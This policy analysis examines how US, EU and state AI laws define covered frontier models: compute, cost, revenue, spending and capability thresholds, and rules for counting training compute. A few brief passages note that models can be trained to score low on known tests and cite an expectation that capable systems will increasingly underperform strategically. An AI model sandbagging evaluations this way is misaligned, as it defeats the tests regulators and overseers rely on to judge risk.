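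Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the Trump administration's framework for reviewing AI models before release, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The records included a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

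### Voluntary review or licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result "de facto" licensing. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, listed among the unknowns which models the framework covered and who had access to it. His main argument, which he had made in August, was that no single step amounted to licensing, but after the government forced one company to withdraw its models, others could hardly refuse a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

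OpenAI's statements show that the government asked for a limited release and that the company agreed. Conner infers that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic. The statements don't establish this, but the inference is reasonable because only two weeks separated the events. If he is right, a developer deciding whether it is covered has to consider what officials might do as well as the text of the law.

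### The case for secrecy and speed

The government withheld the framework, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the privileges that protect internal advice. It withheld messages naming the partners cleared for early access partly because the names came from developers' confidential customer lists.

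There is a sensible argument for keeping the benchmark secret. If the government published its tests of hacking ability, attackers would learn which techniques worried it most, and developers could train a model to score just under the cutoff. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the plan for a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and considers it a stronger basis for review than Biden's order.

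The speed of the June action can also be defended, because if a jailbreak did expose dangerous abilities, anyone with an account could have used them while officials spent months writing a rule. In his August article for the Center for American Progress, Conner himself accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Critics replied that the government could act against dangerous models without hiding its criteria. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said that its approval requirements changed constantly and were secret "even to the administration itself". *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*,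 a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that most laboratory staff lack security clearances. Engineers may therefore be unable to read the criteria for reviewing the models they build, even at a company inside the process.

The critics have the stronger argument about scope. A government can keep its tests secret and still announce which models it will test. For example, it could ask every developer planning a model above a published amount of training compute to contact it, and then run classified tests on those models. Urgency may explain why officials published no criteria on June 12, but not why they were still withholding the framework at the end of October.

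### What the secrecy cost

Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes litigation software, lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of development. The *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), a sworn statement by its chief executive for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, describes the effects. Two engineers were using the model at the time, and Rothrock had four large projects under way. Legion had tuned its software to the behavior of particular models, so switching to another could delay development by weeks.

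Legion was without the model for 18 days. OpenAI's customers waited at least 12 days after the limited release of GPT-5.6 for the government to approve a broad one. Both figures measure the effect of government intervention, not of unclear scope alone. A published rule could have required the same withdrawal and left Legion without the model for just as long, although the company might have prepared for it.

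Because companies did not know the criteria, they could not judge the risk of another withdrawal, and this affected what they spent and what they decided not to do. At Legion, Rothrock was considering whether to take engineers off product development to build backups on other companies' models and on Legion's own hardware, but he could not tell whether this would be prudent or wasteful. All of Legion's software developers except him were in Canada, so he also had to make staffing decisions without knowing whether the government would restrict foreign nationals again.

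Tom Chavez, an investor who founds AI start-ups, made a similar complaint about financing in the *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026). He said his firm was about to fund two new companies without knowing what the government required of the models they would depend on. Chavez had run data businesses under strict privacy laws in Europe and the United States, and some of his companies existed because published rules had created demand for their products. He argued that secret rules favor established companies because only they can learn the criteria.

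Both men were supporting one side of a lawsuit, and Legion had already sued the government over the June order. In that earlier case, it called the harm to its Canadian developers "existential", but it was still operating in late August. Neither man put a dollar figure on his losses. Their statements are good evidence that some businesses changed or worried about their plans, but they cannot show how common this was or how much investment it prevented.

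Larger companies also have reason to object to unclear rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that a company gains nothing from complying by a wide margin, while greater uncertainty makes a regulator more likely to find fault. They use this to explain why big corporations sometimes accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. Some people in the technology industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation by the end of June 2026, according to a Politico report summarized in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

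### Arguing about scope first

When a law's boundary is unclear, a regulator may have to prove that the law applies before anyone considers whether a product is dangerous. The Commerce Department could have faced that problem in June. Its export rules restrict the release of certain technology to foreign nationals, and it was doubtful that selling access to a model counted as a release. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the department had said that potential access to outputs that do not yet exist is not a release.

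The department might instead have listed the models themselves as controlled items. According to the essay, that is unlikely because the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

Legion sued on June 23, the government withdrew its order a week later, and Legion dropped the case, so no court settled the question. Taxpayers and the company had paid for lawyers, and nobody learned whether the department could do the same thing again. The case also didn't test whether the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed. If it was, a ruling that the export rules didn't apply would have left the public exposed until the government found another legal basis.

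### The same model under different definitions

Definitions can also be clear but differ between jurisdictions. CSIS compared nine state, international and industry frameworks and found that their requirements for developers were largely the same: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The frameworks differed more in scope, including how large a model had to be to be covered and whether companies other than its developer had duties. A developer can therefore reuse much of its safety work across jurisdictions, but has to check separately whether each law applies.

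A bill pending in Michigan bases coverage on spending instead of compute. It would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. A company that trained twenty models for $5 million each could be covered without coming near California's threshold of 10^26 operations. It would need to track its spending for Michigan and its computing for California.

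Extra definitions also give a developer more chances to be wrong. If it is 95% sure of its position under each of five laws, and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only 77% sure of being right about all five. In practice the doubts overlap, because a company unsure how to count its training compute will have the same problem under every law that uses compute. A spending test would add a new source of doubt, and the unpublished federal framework already does. A developer can use a model's total operations to determine whether it is a "frontier model" in the three states, but not whether it is a "covered frontier model" under the federal framework.

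The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warned that the patchwork of state laws would grow more complicated if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions. It did not estimate the cost, and it wrote before New York adopted California's definitions. Most of the potential cost would now come from future laws.

The House draft would go further and impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate model development. Developers would have fewer definitions to check, but no state could use such a law to cover a dangerous model that the federal definition missed.

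## What makes a good test of coverage, and how the candidates compare

Whether Congress or the states define covered models, lawmakers have to choose what to measure. So far they have mostly chosen training compute. They could also measure a model's cost, capabilities or number of users, or the developer's revenue or research budget. California's legislature described what a good measure should offer when it ordered the yearly review of its definitions.

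### California's three criteria

The California Department of Technology must consider three properties when it recommends a definition. Determination in advance is the extent to which people can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, whether they will be frontier developers or large frontier developers. A definition that gives them an answer between training and release therefore partly meets this criterion. Simplicity is how easy it is to determine whether a person or a model is covered. External verifiability means that parties other than the developer can check the answer.

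A measure can do well on two of these criteria and badly on the third. A developer knows before training how much data it will use and can easily count the amount, but outsiders usually cannot see the data. A published test of hacking ability can be easy to run and repeat, but nobody can run it until the model exists. A company can budget its AI research a year ahead and let an auditor check the accounts, but someone has to decide which salaries and experiments count as AI research.

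A measure can also meet all three criteria and still pick out the wrong companies. A supermarket chain can find in its accounts that it has $600 million in sales, and its auditors can confirm the figure, but this doesn't show whether the chain has trained a model. The legislature addressed this problem separately by telling the department to keep the definitions aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and, for the upper tier, at well-resourced developers.

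### The California Report

The three criteria closely match those in a chapter of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024. The report calls them determination time, measurability and external verifiability. Measurability is a little broader than simplicity because it also depends on whether people agree how to take the measurement, and disagreement can stall a law. On verifiability, the report cites experience with an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that a law may achieve little if each company decides alone whether it is covered.

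The report sorted thresholds into four types:

- Developer-level thresholds look at the company. US workplace safety rules, for example, excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records.
- Cost-level thresholds look at the resources that went into a model, including money and computing power.
- Model-level thresholds look at the finished model, for instance its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. US law similarly limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, as measured in a laboratory.
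- Impact-level thresholds look at a model's effects, such as how many people use it. The EU already has stricter rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there.

Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to start from the law's purpose. Revenue or headcount suits a law meant to spare start-ups, and test results suit one meant to prevent misuse. For frontier AI, they advised against company-wide measures such as revenue, because small companies can build influential models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. They found test results and impact more promising, but doubted that existing tests were trustworthy enough or that developers could always count their users. Among measures of the resources used to build a model, they considered training compute perhaps the most attractive, but only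 as an easy first filter used alongside other measures.

California's legislature followed this advice only in part. It used compute alone to decide which foundation models are frontier models, and revenue, a general company measure, to separate the two tiers of developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a follow-up from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in carrying out the law.

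In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment on a draft of the 2025 report, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) asked for four more criteria. Both worked at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in a personal capacity. Risk-tracking is how closely a measure follows the risk the law is meant to reduce. Resilience to circumvention is how hard the measure is to game. Clarity is how confidently a company can predict that the law will affect it, and how quickly regulators can settle any doubts. Flexibility is whether the measure stays accurate over time, either by adjusting itself or by being easy for officials to update. Clarity overlaps with California's first two criteria, but the other three are new, and the candidates differ most on them.

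### Training compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available measure for identifying models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training and calculate it easily afterwards, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify it without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with the developer's budget, so a high threshold spares small companies.

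The argument that training compute tracks risk starts with scaling laws, the regularities researchers have found in how a model's prediction errors fall as compute rises. A model that makes fewer prediction errors tends to be better at other tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them, so their failures matter more.

Compute is also fairly hard to game. A French employer could report 49 workers while still employing a fiftieth, but a developer that actually cuts its training compute to avoid the law will generally end up with a weaker model. If its methods stay the same, it will also have reduced the risk that the law was aimed at.

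Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to make developers notify regulators and test their models. They would then base the required safeguards mainly on the test results, not on compute.

### What compute misses

Critics such as the AI developer Cohere and the Center for Data Innovation doubt the link between compute and capability. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research lab. The paper argues that thresholds work in medicine and aviation because the measured quantity is clearly related to the danger. But an AI developer can improve a model without much more training compute by removing duplicate data, fine-tuning the model or letting it use tools. Risk also depends on things that compute does not measure, such as what the training data contained and where people use the model.

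Cohere's examples include Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights but performed worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. This compares the models' size, and a small model can still use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on more data. Even so, Llama-3 8B took only about a fifth of Falcon's compute, by their developers' published figures. It also came out seven months later, when training methods had improved.

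Some of Heim and Koessler's own figures support the critics. Improvements after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, yet fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute. At the lower figure, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 and still be far below the US threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses to answer each question have both become more important since Heim and Koessler wrote. A threshold for training compute does not count the compute used to answer questions.

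Much of this disagreement is about how well a compute threshold holds up over time. Compute is a decent guide to which models are most capable among those built with similar methods in the same year. A fixed number becomes a worse guide as methods improve, and that may now be happening within months. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (December 2026) judged, but did not measure, that a newly trained model below 10^25 operations could probably beat larger models that were several months older. Cohere itself asked for thresholds that change over time and for additional measures, which is close to what Heim and Koessler propose.

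Regulators could try to account for better training methods by using effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by an estimate of how efficiently the developer used them. If one operation now achieves what five used to, a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations would count as 10^26. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute would track risk better but consider it much harder to measure. Outsiders would also struggle to check the multiplier, because it depends on training methods that developers keep secret.

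### Training cost

New York's original act and California's SB 1047 both combined a compute test with a cost floor of $100 million. The cost of a training run is roughly

cost = operations ÷ operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

A fixed cost floor exempts larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper. If a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second (3.6 × 10^18 an hour) and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $56 million, and a training run reaches a $100 million floor at 1.8 × 10^26 operations. With a new chip that does twice the work for the same price, the run reaches the floor at 3.6 × 10^26. Training methods are also improving, so the exempted models become more capable for their size.

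A developer can estimate its costs in advance only if the law says which prices to use. A company that owns its chips might count what it paid for them and their electricity, while a start-up renting the same chips pays the market rate. Bommasani and colleagues note that differences like this make monetary cost hard to compare across developers. Anyone checking the figure would need to know the price as well as the amount of computing. A cost test spares cheap projects, but otherwise it works like a compute test with less certainty about which models are covered.

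### Company revenue

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the committee amended California's SB 53 so that a company needed $100 million in annual revenue, as well as enough compute, to count as a "large developer". The revenue requirement was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised the figure to $500 million, one of several changes that a second Assembly analysis attributes to opponents' concerns.

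Revenue does well on all three of California's criteria. The law uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so on January 1 a developer knows whether it will be above the threshold for the next 12 months. The figure comes from ordinary accounts, which auditors and tax authorities already examine. A developer can't easily avoid the threshold by moving sales to another company in its group, because the law counts affiliates' revenue too.

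Revenue alone, though, hardly tracks risk. It works tolerably in California because it applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, so the supermarket chain is not covered. There it serves only to identify developers that can afford heavier duties, and it does so imperfectly because it misses a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales, which can certainly afford to write a risk framework.

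### Research spending and SB 27

Research spending is a company measure more closely tied to AI. It also fits the broader argument that Dean Ball and the Yale legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan made in 2025 for regulating companies instead of models. Risks can come from what a company does as a whole, including its research, its security and its internal use of AI. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, similarly argue that safety auditors should examine the whole organization, because a model can cause harm even if the company never sells it.

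A company-level test can also give developers more stable answers. A company that spends far more than the threshold knows the law applies to it and does not have to reconsider the question for every new or modified model.

Even if duties should fall on companies, regulators still need a way to identify which companies are covered. SB 53 already puts its duties on developers, but it identifies them by the compute used to train their models. Brundage and colleagues also want to audit whole companies, but they define frontier AI by what the models can do.

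Two bills introduced in California on December 7, 2026 would use research spending as a test. AB 1 would apply its strongest requirements to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). It would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). AB 1's spending test, like the one in New York's original act, could apply to a start-up with no sales but not to a company with billions in revenue.

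The other bill, SB 27, is meant to slow AI development. It would limit the share of its computing power that a "very large frontier developer" could devote to frontier AI research. As Lifland and colleagues describe the definition, such a developer has

- spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the last 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and
- trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

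Only research on models above 10^25 operations counts toward the $1 billion. A company that spends $900 million on these models and $400 million on smaller ones would not be covered, while one that spends $1.05 billion on these models alone would be. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could easily escape the cap by moving research to models just below 10^25 operations. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its flaws.

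The spending test is also harder to apply than California's revenue test. An engineer may prepare data for both large and small models, and the company would have to divide her salary between them. Because the 12 months are not tied to the calendar, a company could cross the line on any day of the year. For example, a company that spent $80 million a month for a year, or $960 million in total, and then $100 million a month from January would pass $1 billion in March. The company could foresee this, but outsiders could not, because they lack its internal accounts. The bill would require companies to report how they divide their computing power, but not to have the reports independently verified until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

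### Capability tests

A test of what a model can do comes closest to measuring what most of these laws are about. If lawmakers fear that a model could help criminals attack a power grid, its hacking ability is a better measure of that risk than the compute used to train it. Arnold and Bernardo also consider such tests easier to keep relevant, because a given level of hacking ability remains dangerous however little compute it takes to reach.

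One drawback is that results arrive after training, too late for duties that begin when training starts. The tests are also complicated. A laboratory testing a toy for lead has an accepted method and a legal limit, but a company testing a model for hacking ability has to choose the tasks, the tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and what score counts as dangerous. Two competent teams could therefore reach different answers about the same model. A legislature could specify all this, but would then have to update the test as models changed.

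Bommasani and colleagues see it as a strength of capability tests that outsiders can repeat them to verify the results. But Brundage and colleagues write that published results often leave out important details of the method, which makes independent verification nearly impossible. These views are compatible, since outsiders could repeat a test if the law gave them those details and access to the model. Even then, the result might understate the model's capabilities. A developer can train a model to do badly on a known test, and Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to increasingly underperform strategically.

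### Distance behind the leading model

Lawmakers could also compare models with one another. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly looks for models that outperform everything that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

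The threshold in this test rises as the best models improve, so legislatures don't have to update it. Suppose the best model scored 60 a year ago and the best one today scores 80. A model that scores 65 is covered now, but it won't be once the best score from a year earlier has risen above 65.

Developers can also predict the cutoff. For a model due out in nine months, the cutoff will be the best score from three months ago, which is already public. The developer still can't be sure of its own model's score, as with any capability test.

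However, the number of covered models depends on how fast the field is moving. If last year's best score had been 78 instead of 60, only models scoring at least 78 would be covered, although those scoring 65 would be just as dangerous. When progress speeds up, the law covers many more models. The test also misses specialized models, such as one trained on biological data that does badly on general benchmarks but could help design a pathogen.

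Brundage and colleagues chose their definition for a paper about audits and did not propose it as legal text. They accept that cruder measures, such as compute, revenue and spending, are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why legislators prefer them.

### Number of users

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists factors for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, including user numbers. One factor is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, for example because it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Counting users makes sense for some harms. If thousands of companies use the same model to screen job applicants, a flaw in it could affect people across a whole economy.

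A developer cannot count users before release, and a model can become popular quickly. Regulators could inspect the records of a company that runs its own service. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, and neither the developer nor the regulator may know how many people do. User numbers are also a poor guide to misuse, since one criminal using an obscure model may do more harm than a million people using a popular one for everyday tasks.

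### Using two tests together

Because every measure has gaps, lawmakers often combine two. The effect on certainty depends on whether a developer has to meet both tests or only one. If p and q are its chances of meeting each test, and the doubts are unrelated, its chance of being covered is

p × q if the law requires both

p + q − p × q if either is enough

New York's original act covered a model only if it met both the compute test and the cost test. A developer planning 5 × 10^25 operations knew that the act would not cover its model, without having to estimate its costs. One planning 1.5 × 10^26 was sure to meet the compute test, but if it saw a 50% chance that its costs would exceed $100 million, it saw the same chance that its model would be covered. With the compute test alone, it would have been certain that its model would be covered.

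If a model only has to meet one of the two tests, a developer above the compute threshold knows that it is covered, but one far below the threshold still has to consider the other test. The EU's approach is similar in this respect, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP.

A second test adds little uncertainty if developers already know whether they meet it. California's revenue test adds less than New York's cost floor did, because companies know last year's revenue but may have to guess next year's computing prices.

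Annex XIII lists many more factors, including the number of weights, the size of the data set, the cost or duration of training, energy consumption and benchmark results, alongside reach. This lets the Commission consider more of what makes a model risky, but because the annex gives no formula for weighing the factors, a developer can only predict how officials will judge its model.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a compute threshold first and capability tests afterwards, an approach that Heim and Koessler favor, as do Arnold and Bernardo. Suppose 100 developers are planning models and 90 of them are below the compute threshold. Those 90 know from the start that they have no duties. The other ten know that they must notify the regulator and test their models, and after training they learn whether they also need special safeguards. Lawmakers could then set a lower compute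 threshold, because a mediocre model that crossed it would face a round of tests instead of the full set of duties. The approach would still miss any dangerous models among the 90.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exempting a model from some duties later, for example if months of use have shown that it adds little to a particular risk. Such exemptions do not make coverage harder to predict, because a developer can plan on having all the duties without relying on an exemption.

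The table compares the seven measures. Its first two columns cover most of what Arnold and Bernardo mean by clarity.

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Tracks risk? | Hard to game? | Stays accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Fairly | Partly, through cloud providers | Roughly, among models of the same period | Fairly, until methods improve | No, needs frequent updates |
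| Training cost | Yes, if the law fixes the prices | Less than compute | Partly, if they know the prices | Less well than compute | Less than compute | No, exempts larger models as computing gets cheaper |
| Company revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | Yes, auditors and tax authorities | Barely | Yes, if affiliates count | Mostly, as a measure of what a company can afford |
| Research spending | Usually, from the budget | No, costs are hard to divide | Only with access to internal accounts | Somewhat, for the company as a whole | Not very, costs can move between projects | Partly, misses companies that learn to do more with less |
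| Capability tests | No | No, unless the law specifies the test | Yes, with access and a published method | Best of the seven for misuse | Not very, scores can be kept low | Yes, if officials renew the tests |
| Number of users | No, only after release | Fairly | Partly, but not for downloadable models | Well for widespread failures, badly for misuse | Fairly | Mostly |
| Distance behind the leading model | The cutoff often, the model's own score no | Only with agreed benchmarks | Yes, with access to the model | Well for general models, badly for specialized ones | Not very, scores can be kept low | Yes, but coverage varies with the pace of progress |

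## How training compute is counted and who can check it

Before a training run, a developer chooses the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips. A short formula converts those choices into a number of operations, so a developer can quickly tell which side of a threshold it is on unless the total is close. Close cases are harder because the laws are unclear about whether some kinds of computation count as training. Outsiders usually lack the inputs they would need to check the total.

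### Two formulas

One formula starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the model's weights and similar adjustable numbers. D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model processes in training. If the model processes the same text twice, each token counts twice.

*Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, explains that the 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text a model reads at once, so it underestimates the total for training on very long documents.

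Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. The annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines includes a model with 600 million parameters that took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active, takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. A developer that entered all 2 trillion parameters by mistake would get 2.4 × 10^26 operations and conclude that the model was above the US threshold.

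The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, and H is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second. U is utilization, the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30% to 50%.

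Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. It uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and expects 40% utilization. The two formulas give

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

The totals differ by about 30%, but both are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the states' 10^26, so the developer knows whether its model exceeds the threshold in each of the four laws.

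The chips may have been less busy than the developer expected, since the formulas would give the same total at 31% utilization. The chips may also have repeated some calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add up to a third to the number of operations. The Commission does not require developers to count these repeated operations, so in that case the lower total would be the right one for the EU.

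### A developer's own calculation

Epoch AI prefers the first formula when it has the details, because the second usually requires a guess about utilization. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models for legal and other professional work, shows how much that guess can matter. The report applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of training. It estimates 85% utilization for the longest stage, in which 128 chips ran for about 12 days, and 35% to 66% for the other stages. The total for the larger model was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times what the formula would have given with 30% utilization assumed throughout.

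They had measured utilization while training a smaller model and applied the results to the larger one. The 85% figure is also far above Epoch AI's typical range. The Commission asks for the average "GPU utilisation" without defining it. Engineers sometimes use that term for the share of time a chip is busy, which is usually higher than the share of its peak speed it reaches, and this might explain the high figure.

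None of this changes the result for the Thomson models. At 100% utilization, the total would still be 7.1 × 10^23, a fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total excludes the training of the open model the developers started from. For a developer whose estimate was 6 × 10^24, the same factor of 2.2 would determine whether the presumption applied.

### What counts as training

Even a developer with perfect records needs to know which operations to count. California's SB 53 lists the stages of training to include but gives no further rules on counting. The Commission's annex is much more detailed and uses two counts. For the 10^23 figure that indicates a general-purpose model, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they should generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

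Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed seven principles meant to keep developers from gaming the count:

- Count everything the developer spends on the project.
- Leave out openly available resources that others produced.
- Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
- Allow reasonable estimates.
- Require an itemized report that auditors can check.
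- Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
- Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favors stricter regulation of advanced AI, and the institute funds the other two. The paper criticizes earlier guidelines from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, which recommended a narrower count.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and is then adjusted based on the rewards they receive. Researchers disagree on whether to count the compute used to write the answers. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for each token the model writes and 6 for each token used to adjust it. *Planner-R1* (2025) counts only the adjustments, although it notes that writing and adjusting usually take similar amounts of compute.

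Whether regulators count the compute used to generate training data can determine whether a law applies. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters generates 8 trillion tokens and its developer then trains it further on the best 2 trillion. Generating the tokens takes 3.2 × 10^24 operations and the further training takes 2.4 × 10^24. If the main training run took 9.6 × 10^25, the total is 9.8 × 10^25 without generation and 1.02 × 10^26 with it, which exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but does not make clear whether that includes generating the tokens. The EU's general rule for its 10^25 threshold suggests that generation should count there.

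Developers also use models to generate synthetic training data for other models. Under the EU annex, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count the compute used in failed data-generation experiments if it discards the results. The two cases may be hard to tell apart when a developer generates ten batches, keeps one and describes the other nine as experiments.

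The EU exempts publicly accessible synthetic data from the compute count because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. A developer could therefore publish its own synthetic data and leave out the compute used to generate it. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators exempt open resources in general but count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the model.

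**Experiments and rejected versions.** Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports summarized in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The EU annex excludes exploratory research that improves a model only through the lessons people learn from it. Casper and colleagues would count more, including the rejected versions when a developer trains several and releases the best, because they regard those versions as part of the project. If the released version took 6 × 10^25 operations and the rejected ones 5 × 10^25, the model exceeds the US threshold only if the rejected versions are counted.

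The broad count is harder to game, but it makes coverage harder to predict because a developer can plan its main run without knowing how many attempts will fail. The developer would also have to divide the compute for a shared experiment among the models it helped. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain ambiguous and propose that developers explain their choices in the itemized report. The narrow count works better for a law that imposes duties from the first day of training.

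**Teacher models.** When a developer trains a model on the outputs of another (distillation), the EU annex also leaves out the compute used to train that other model, the "teacher". Casper and colleagues consider this a loophole. They point out that DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but did not include the cost of R1, a more powerful model from which V3 had learned. But the two are hard to separate because R1 is itself a further-trained version of V3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A law that counted teacher models' compute would need a rule to avoid counting the same training twice.

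A developer can combine two models by averaging their weights, which takes very little compute. In the EU, the merged model's training compute includes the compute used to train both original models. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each are below the systemic-risk threshold, but merging them produces a model above it, at 1.2 × 10^25. SB 53 has no rule on merging.

Chips can perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. The EU counts all operations equally whatever their precision, which keeps the definition simple, but anyone estimating compute from the chips used and how long they ran has to know which number format the developer used. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical model trained for a week on one chip. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits, which could change the estimate by a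 factor of four. Epoch AI also counts a combined multiply-and-add instruction as two operations, because chip makers usually do, so a developer that counted it as one would halve its total.

A training threshold doesn't count the compute used for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates how much this could matter with a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts.

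It can also be unclear whether compute counts as training or inference. Suppose a developer trains a new model on its old model's conversations with customers. Because those conversations are private, model-generated text, the EU annex could be read to include the compute that produced them, even though the developer originally used it to serve customers.

| Item | EU annex, for the 10^25 threshold | California SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
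|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, but unclear for writing the answers | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Exploratory experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned | Rejected versions count, basic research is unclear |
| Training a teacher model | Need not count | Not mentioned | Counts, unless others released it openly |
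| Fine-tuning only for safety | Counts | Counts | Exempt, with a justification |
| Safety tests | Need not count | Not mentioned | Exempt, with a justification |
| Permitted error | 30% | None stated | Reasonable estimates, with limits left to regulators |
| When to estimate | Before the main run, then throughout the model's life | No set time, but planned compute matters | Not mentioned |

### The EU's 30% margin

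The Commission lets providers choose their own method for estimating training compute, provided that in their best judgment the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that has to notify the Commission must give the total to two significant figures and describe how it was estimated.

If E is the estimate, the true total can be anywhere from 0.7 × E to 1.3 × E. An estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 therefore means the model is under the EU threshold, and one above about 1.4 × 10^25 means it is over. In between, the provider can't be sure. A model with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 might really have taken 1.1 × 10^25. The provider would have followed the annex, but the presumption in the AI Act depends on the actual amount of computation, not the estimate. The guidelines don't explain what would happen if an audit later produced the higher figure. A sensible reading is that the provider would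 have to notify the Commission once it learned the true total, but wouldn't face a penalty for the earlier estimate. The Commission could remove the doubt by putting this in writing.

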